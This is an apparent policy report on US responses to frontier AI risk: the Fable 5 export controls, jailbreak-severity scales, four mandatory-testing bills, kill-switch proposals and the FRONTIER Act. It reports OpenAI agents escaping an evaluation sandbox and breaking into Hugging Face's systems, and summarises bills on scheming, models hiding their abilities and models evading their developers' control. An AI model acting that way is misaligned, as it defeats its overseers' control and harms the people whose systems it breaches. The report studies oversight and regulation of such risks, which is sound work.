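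That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps officials thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for such a model. Otherwise, either Lutnick acted before his testers had finished or he disregarded their findings. The government could settle the question by publishing the evaluation with the technical details removed.

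### An impossible condition and an ordinary settlement

White House officials first told *WIRED* that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could give such a guarantee. Testers can find gaps, but they can't prove that none remain, because people can phrase a request to a chatbot in more ways than a developer can try.

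Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. Stricter classifiers would keep more programmers from getting help with ordinary bugs, and someone might still find a way around them. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, a related attack, may never be completely solved.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, described a more limited goal. The company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that each one unlocks little, or very hard to find, and it monitors use to catch the rest. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

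The administration eventually accepted far less than it had first demanded. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick also relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

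In its announcement, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry standard. Much of this resembles the voluntary measures for developers in the June order, and Anthropic had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. The threat probably sped up and expanded this existing cooperation.

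Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how much ability it adds beyond tools that are already available
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can learn the technique

Such a scale would have been useful on June 12. If eight other models could produce the same result, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure, and officials would have had to explain why they still wanted a recall. But developers drew up the scale and would often be scoring flaws in their own products, so a government relying on it would need someone independent to check the scores.

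### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

The White House was soon able to restrict a release without sending a letter. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a "small group of trusted partners". The company had already shown the models to the government and told officials which partners would take part. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI hadn't planned to limit the release and did so at the White House's request.

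OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward wider release within weeks. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman told staff that it wasn't the company's "preferred" method and that he hoped to agree on a more "sustainable" one for later launches.

No statute or order required OpenAI to agree. But it had just seen the government force its closest rival's products offline after the rival refused a request, and ignoring that would have been reckless. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order.

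This is the most effective enforcement the voluntary review has had, but also the hardest to oversee, because a judge has nothing to review when a company agrees to a private request. Anthropic, by contrast, received a document that lawyers could analyze and a customer could challenge in court.

### "No law. No process. No oversight."

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who favored a strong federal role or had worked for the administration. Lau and colleagues quote Dean Ball, the main author of the AI Action Plan, complaining that the government's approval requirements kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball had inside knowledge, but he also had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, which was subject to the same requirements.

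Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected on competitive grounds. "When ad hoc executive actions replace clear standards, America risks surrendering its lead," he said, adding that dangerous technology may also get out. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains why the lead could suffer. If American controls are too strict, foreign buyers turn to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries have more reason to develop their own. A German company that lost Fable 5 overnight might want a second supplier that Washington can't cut off. The argument about competing with China can therefore also count against security measures, if they make American products unreliable.

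Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." She used the episode to argue for a federal law. She and Jay Obernolte had already released a draft of one, the Great American AI Act.

On June 18, Obernolte and three other House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

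Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications get. That explains how Lutnick could act so fast, but it doesn't show that he met the separate notice requirement.

Many people also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had blacklisted it in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the quick settlement suggests that he didn't want a lasting ban. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor officials could show whether the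 government was treating the company differently from others.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, who had been building the product with Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind during a suspension can't catch up later. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute.

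Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried about the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a competitor such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Three days later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6.

The case might have established whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, but Legion dropped its claims once Lutnick lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic, which had chosen to comply and negotiate, wasn't a party to the case. The legal theory remains untested, so the department can use it again and a developer can still argue that it is unlawful.

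### A binding order without a rule

The June 12 letter was the strongest AI safety measure the administration had taken, judged by enforcement alone. It put a duty backed by criminal penalties on a named company, which obeyed the same evening. No bill in Congress could have taken effect that fast. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks claimed, this kind of power would have been valuable, because writing a regulation takes months and an attacker may need only a day.

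The need for speed doesn't explain what happened after the emergency. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" his decision if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but as Spencer Fane notes, he gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are secret and bind only Anthropic, so a competitor with an equally capable model doesn't know what safeguards it needs.

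Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had worked out which technical features of a model worried it, it could turn the episode into a general rule by publishing a control in a special category for newly identified technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold. BIS doesn't appear to have published such a control by early December. Its November rule on rented computing power covers chips and servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS again claimed authority over remote access, although the Remote Access Security Act still hadn't become law. In the same rule, BIS formally removed the 2025 control on model weights, which it had already stopped enforcing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As a result, the general export rules covered less of a frontier model in December than they had on paper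 in June.

Export law is also poorly suited to this danger. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners' access, but an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 just as easily. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked customers' passports at signup could comply with an identical letter and still sell the model to any American, including one planning to attack a hospital.

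## Bills for mandatory testing on national-security grounds

A statute could hold every developer to the same published test and guard against American criminals as well as foreign ones. Between December 2024 and November 2026, members of Congress introduced at least four bills that would make developers submit frontier models for government testing or review. The sponsors all cited national security, but they disagreed about which dangers to test for and what the government could do after a bad result. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

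### Romney's review office

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with the power to keep a model off the market, although its title suggests a plan to speed up AI development.

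The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting order. To be covered, a model also had to be available to American users and either be general-purpose or specialize in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to run the office's evaluation, submit the results and give notice of its plans.

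The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days. Its staff would have compared the model with a baseline of what a person could do toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack without such a model. A chatbot that only repeated what a student could find in a library would add little. If the safeguards were inadequate, the head of the office could prohibit the release. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

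Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and a developer that broke any of the bill's rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill didn't expressly require developers to wait while the office did its work. Unless the department used its power to write rules on timing, a company could have sent its notice and released the model the next day, before the model could be prohibited.

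Romney and his cosponsors also wanted to make developers follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Congress still hasn't required this of the whole industry. Section 6601, which it passed a year later, only directs the NSA to write guidance.

The bill never names China. Its findings mention terrorists and "adversarial nation state regimes", and its sponsors wanted American industry to "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". The security framing is clearest in the limit on the office's power, since it could require tests only for the five kinds of attack. It could study other risks and report to Congress, but a model that resisted being shut down could still have passed the required evaluation. The bill had no earlier, broader version to show that the framing led the sponsors to drop those other risks, and they may have wanted a narrow bill from the start.

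They introduced the bill about two weeks before the end of that Congress, when it lapsed and Romney retired from the Senate.

### Hawley and Blumenthal on loss of control

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. They kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but gave the testing to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Within 90 days, the department would have to set up a program of classified tests, conducted by testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

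Hawley and Blumenthal covered far more dangers than Romney had. Their definition of loss of control includes a system that pursues goals its operators didn't intend or undermines attempts to shut it down. They list scheming separately, as when a system hides its real abilities from its developer. The program would also look for:

- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could turn the system into a weapon
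- threats to critical infrastructure
- significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market

This covers much of what critics say the security framing leaves out. The sponsors put national security first among their reasons, but they also listed public safety, civil liberties and jobs. They don't name China, although it is on the federal list of foreign adversaries that the bill uses.

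Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer would have to take part in the program and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. Romney's bill set the same figure as the maximum fine.

However, a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a terrible test result. The department would give the developer a formal report and recommend precautions, but the bill would not let it stop the release. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a commentary by a blogger who follows security legislation, concludes that the bill would give the department no formal oversight of developers, yet would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow.

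The sponsors evidently hoped the testing program would grow. Within 360 days, the department would have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Legislators who wanted only a testing program had reason to hesitate over that clause. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, favors light regulation, and it doesn't appear to have moved since.

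### Warner's 21 days

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act on July 21, 2026. He had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

The fullest analysis of Warner's bill is *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding. The bill would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. It would identify frontier models by capability rather than by counting computing operations, covering any that do well, or "could be modified" to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would write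 and update the tests used to decide which models qualify.

A definition based on ability stays useful longer than a computing threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. But it is less predictable, because a company can count its operations before it starts training but may not know until training ends whether its model will do well on the board's tests.

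The NSA would have no power to approve or reject a model. It would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", but the developer could ignore it. If the agency needed 40 days to finish testing, the developer could still release the model on day 22. King & Spalding describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing.

Warner's penalties are lighter too. A developer that withheld access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or $36.5 million over a year. But the attorney general would first have to give it seven days' notice. According to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks legislation, the developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and correcting the violation within those seven days. A company could therefore launch a model without telling the NSA and keep selling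 it for up to a week after receiving notice without being fined, as long as it then complied.

Even so, Warner's bill would improve on the voluntary review in Trump's June order. Access would be compulsory and would cover more than hacking. A public registry would list the models that count as frontier models, whereas the White House hasn't even published the terms of its framework. Independent researchers could also use the NSA's testing facilities at a subsidized price, with limits on what they could publish.

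On August 3, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They complained that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They concluded that a "competitiveness-enhancing process" for evaluating models would need a statute.

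This is a better argument than a general appeal to beat China, because it identifies how the United States could lose customers. But it supports clear rules of any kind, because a law that barred the government from interfering with releases would be as predictable as one that required tests.

PRIA's summary lists no cosponsors, and King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

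### The American AI Security Act, step by step

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and that the NSA would examine the models. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

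Northgate Labs, the invented company that declined the voluntary review, would have to take part in this one. Suppose it finishes a covered model and gives the NSA access on March 1. It also has to describe how it trained the model, what safety tests it ran and how it plans to release the model. The NSA has 30 days, until March 31, to finish its review. Late in March, its reviewers find that the model can plan an attack on a hospital network, and the agency takes the 30-day extension, to April 30.

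On April 20 the NSA recommends a stronger filter and closer monitoring of new accounts. Northgate could release the model without adopting these recommendations under the June order, but this bill would generally require it to implement them first. If that takes two weeks, the model goes on sale in early May.

If the NSA is still testing on April 30 and has recommended nothing, the government has missed its deadline, so Northgate may release the model without the filter.

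The 60-day deadline is a sensible answer to one part of the China race argument. Officials couldn't hold a model indefinitely, and a company would know in advance the longest delay the review itself could cause. Sixty days is still a quarter of an eight-month lead over China, but Northgate could keep training its next model in the meantime, so the review would delay its sales more than its research.

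However, the models that take longest to test are the most likely to escape review. A new kind of ability may require new tests, and a busy agency could easily run out of time on the model that most needed them. If Congress passed the bill without giving the NSA enough staff, release by default could become routine. Congress could reduce the problem by letting officials ask a judge for more time when they had found something serious.

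The rules would also apply when a developer substantially modified a model it had already released. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department defined "substantially". If a large update every two months counted, Northgate could have a model under review almost all year. If only a complete retraining counted, Northgate could add a dangerous ability in an update that nobody had checked.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. His argument is a reason to doubt that the private auditors in the September accord would be enough. MeriTalk doesn't report what penalty the bill would set for releasing a model early.

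Of the four bills, this one is the most closely linked to China, though the link comes from how Gottheimer presented it. He announced it on September 18 together with the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A colleague worried about looking soft on China could support both bills, which together would restrict American and Chinese developers.

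The House sent the testing bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence, with less than two months of the session left. A week after introducing it, Gottheimer was discussing what could pass in the next Congress, when his party will control the House. He named national security and critical infrastructure as the places to start.

### The four bills compared

| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Secure AI Development Act | American AI Security Act |
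|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Romney (R), with senators from both parties | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Warner (D) | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) |
| Introduced | December 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or specialized in a dangerous field | Over 10²⁶ operations | Models that do well, or could do well, at tasks posing serious risks | Foundation models, under Commerce Department rules |
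| Reviewer | New Commerce Department office | Energy Department | NSA | NSA |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs | National security, economic security, public health and safety | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, after a review | Only if the developer refuses to take part | None | Generally, until the developer follows NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
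| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days' notice | Not reported |
| Use of China | "American Dominance" in the title, "foreign adversaries" in the text | Foreign adversaries as one risk among many | Chinese open-weight models, in Warner's case for a statute | Announced with a bill against Chinese models |
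| Status in early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Pending in the Senate | Pending in the Senate | Pending in the House |

The two bills with "American" in the title would let the government hold back a dangerous model, and they cover the narrowest sets of risks. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers the widest set but would let a cooperative developer release any model. Four bills are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a security framing can go along with strong enforcement, as it did for DNA screening, and is more likely to narrow the range of risks covered than to weaken enforcement. A power to block releases is also easier to defend when it applies only to a short list of weapons.

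### The Hugging Face intrusion and the kill-switch bills

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had done it.

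No foreign government or criminal had directed the agents, so the incident put loss of control at the center of a debate that had mostly been about misuse. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, for example by cutting off users. According to a news story on the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, OpenAI's disclosure spurred lawmakers, who were "already on edge" about models' hacking abilities, to push for mandatory testing and incident reports.

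On September 9 Gottheimer and Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited Hugging Face as a reason for it. The act would have NIST write guidelines on how organizations should identify AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Their testing bill, which includes power over releases, came out nine days later alongside a measure against Chinese models. They used the rogue-agent argument for the guidelines, but they argued for the testing bill, which would restrict developers most, on national-security grounds.

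The advocacy groups also changed their emphasis. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, a coalition that included ARI (2026) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, mentioning national security once and China not at all. Eighteen months earlier, the Action Fund had built its requests to the White House around foreign rivals.

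### Two objections on the Senate floor

John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Rand Paul blocked on September 16, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Anews reports that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy's worst case was a model that improved itself until nobody could control it.

Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement. He worried about how it would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Paul's reported reasons don't include China.

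His concern about medical software has some basis. Kennedy's bill is about advanced models, so a simple prescription checker should fall outside it, but a hospital might use a checker built on an advanced model. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June suggests that developers of closed models can already do what Kennedy asks, so the duty would be a small burden on them, though a shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The duty would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't turn off copies on other people's computers.

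On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill from the one he had introduced in July. The measure, which was blocked, was titled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to Belmore.

Cruz's motives for objecting are harder to establish. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he was negotiating a different AI bill, and passing Warner's would have bypassed both his committee and those negotiations. He may also have been concerned about competition with China, which he has argued the US should beat by out-innovating it, but this is an inference from his general position.

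These disputes did not follow party lines neatly. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, and Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally favored heavier regulation but lawmakers disagreed widely within each party.

### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The most serious attempt at a Senate bill came from Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, who were revising an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. Thune's involvement was important because he controlled the Senate's floor time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

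The negotiators considered a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to a Senate aide and a lobbyist in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the plan would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking such steps and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". Unlike a fixed list of weapons, a duty of care can cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but a developer may learn what the duty requires only after something has gone wrong.

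The senators also discussed a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe. A company could challenge the decision before a judge, which would give it more protection than Anthropic had in June. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also reported that the federal government would be able to block releases and that state laws would be overridden. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders that week opposed such a trade if the federal standards were weaker than the state laws they replaced.

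Thune used the China race argument to set a limit on the bill. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any mandatory test, since even a 21-day wait slows a developer a little. He was probably reassuring Republicans rather than proposing a legal standard, but opponents of any particular requirement could quote him against it.

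Other Republican leaders were less supportive. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was "frustrated" by the lack of a bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

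### Did Hugging Face do more than the security framing?

The timing of the bills suggests that the intrusion sped up a change already under way. Warner introduced his testing bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he must have drafted it earlier. In a commentary first published by *Lawfare*, Charlie Bullock dates the "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Within weeks, officials who had dismissed warnings about AI were discussing a mandatory scheme modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Mythos was a security problem in the ordinary sense, because anyone who obtained it could use it to attack American computers.

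The intrusion changed which dangers legislators talked about. Before July, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was the only one of the testing bills compared here that named loss of control as something to test for. Within two months, members of both parties had proposed kill switches and rules for rogue agents, and the majority leader was negotiating over a duty of care. No testing bill had got that far in two years of arguments about foreign adversaries.

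The intrusion was only one cause of the growing alarm, which Reuters linked to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. In the week before Thune spoke to reporters, Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The intrusion probably made such warnings easier to believe, because legislators could point to something AI agents had already done.

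The security framing still shaped the bills. Both 2026 testing bills make the NSA the reviewer, although the Commerce Department's center had been testing models for nearly two years. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs almost four months after the intrusion, but its reviewers would look for dangers from cyberattacks and weapons. They would count an agent that breaks into another company's network because of its hacking ability, but might not count one that deceived its developer without hacking anything.

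The bills' main checks also come at the wrong time to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. They apply before a model's release, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, and one of the two models involved was an internal prototype that no customer could use. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to covering such a case, because a developer would have to cooperate with the Energy Department once it began training a large enough model, but the company could keep using the model internally whatever the department found. The September coalition letter addresses this gap by calling for examinations before developers deploy models "both internally and externally".

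## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The testing bills would send each new model to a government reviewer. Under this draft, the largest developers would instead write their own safety plans, hire licensed auditors to check them, and face fines for breaking them. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

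### One bargain, two justifications

Obernolte and Trahan wanted a law that would survive a change of majority. They argued in a joint op-ed that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Preemption appealed mainly to Republicans and the industry, while the duties appealed mainly to Democrats and safety advocates.

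Supporters defended the draft's preemption and safety provisions differently. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the draft, warned that Americans could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Trahan cited AI's threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce". The preemption section would have Congress declare AI development a matter of "international competitiveness requiring uniform Federal oversight", but the sections on safety plans and audits don't mention competition.

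Houchin's argument supports a single national rule but doesn't show how strict the rule should be. Congress could pass a law stricter than any state's and still spare companies from having to follow 50 different state laws.

The draft's federal duties cover only frontier models, but it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the draft would block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A small company's model could therefore be exempt from both state rules on its development and the new federal duties. States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud, and could still regulate AI after its release.

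Neither party's leaders embraced the bargain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft as written, and some House Republicans worried about innovation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) suggests that the sponsors limited preemption to three years to make it easier to accept, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year version from another bill.

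### What the draft would require

The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, has some duties if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in the previous year. Above $500 million, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

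Nearly all these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a frontier model that does one of the following:

- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that isn't publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
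- evades the control of its developer or user

The last item covers loss of control, a danger that Romney's testing bill had left out. But the definition doesn't cover discrimination or lost jobs, and a cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody would fall below the threshold.

Within a year of the law's passage, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects model weights from theft. The company would also have to follow the framework, so weight security would become an enforceable duty, which Congress has so far avoided imposing. Each company could still largely choose its own level of protection.

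A large developer would also need an audit every six months from an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department's testing center. The auditors would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, which requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could be lenient, because the draft gives no formula for comparing the two. An auditor who expected a model to speed up cancer research might accept a considerable risk of an accident.

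The audit rules also don't require a developer to make the corrections its auditor recommends, only to tell the auditor what it has done about them. The fines are for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, or misreporting the results. A company could therefore follow an inadequate framework exactly and reject the auditor's advice without being fined. The Commerce Secretary could partly fix this weakness by writing regulations on how companies must assess and reduce risks.

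### The price of one late report

Suppose Northgate Labs, the invented company from the earlier examples, took in $600 million last year. On March 1 it discovers that one of its models has escaped from a test and that its staff can't control it. Under the draft, loss of control is a "critical safety incident", as are theft of weights and failure of a model's safeguards. Northgate has 15 days, until March 16, to report the incident confidentially to the testing center. If the model had put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, Northgate would have had 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

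Northgate's managers are negotiating with investors, so they wait and file the report on April 6. The draft sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. From March 17 through April 5 there are 20 such days:

20 days × $1 million = $20 million

The US attorney general would have to sue Northgate to collect the fine, and a judge could set a lower amount. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive incident reports could also sue, unless the federal government had already done so.

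A $20 million fine is about 3% of Northgate's yearly revenue. For a company that took in $50 billion, it would be 0.04%, and the company might consider that worth paying to avoid bad publicity during a fundraising round.

### Three years without state laws, two years with audits

Preemption would begin as soon as the draft became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The preemption and both requirements would expire three years after passage unless Congress renewed them. States could thus lose their powers for three years in exchange for as little as two years of audits.

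In the first year, developers would already have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and the center would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. But if the center were slow to license auditors, companies would have none to hire when the year was up. That could easily happen if Congress authorized the center's larger budget but never appropriated the money.

If Congress let the provisions expire, companies would lose their protection from state laws on the same day they were freed from federal audits. That gives developers who value uniform rules a reason to support renewal. But states would need time to pass new laws or revive old ones, so developers could have another period with few rules.

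### From one draft to 11 bills

The draft covered much more than frontier safety, including school curricula, research grants and forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills, one or more for each committee with jurisdiction. The House Science Committee approved those in its area in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte told a broadband conference that the process was "frustratingly slow."

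The safety provisions went into the *FRONTIER Act* (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), which the two introduced with two more Republicans and two more Democrats on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. Splitting the package let the easier bills advance but separated the frontier safety rules from the grants and workforce programs that might have won them votes.

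| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | The same companies | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
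| Other audits | None | A yearly compliance audit for every company that must publish a framework |
| Audit reports | Go to the government | Published in redacted form |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | A court can order compliance | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
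| State laws displaced | Those on developing any AI model | Those adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

The last row for the FRONTIER Act comes from a summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50, which adds that states would keep their authority to protect consumers and minors.

Northgate could be fined more for its late report under this bill. Its 72-hour deadline would pass on March 4, and by April 6 it would have been in violation for 32 full days, so the maximum fine would be $32 million. Northgate would no longer need a licensed verifier, because its revenue is too small, but it would still need a yearly audit if it had spent $2 billion on AI over three years. That audit would check only whether Northgate had followed its own framework, so no outside auditor would have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

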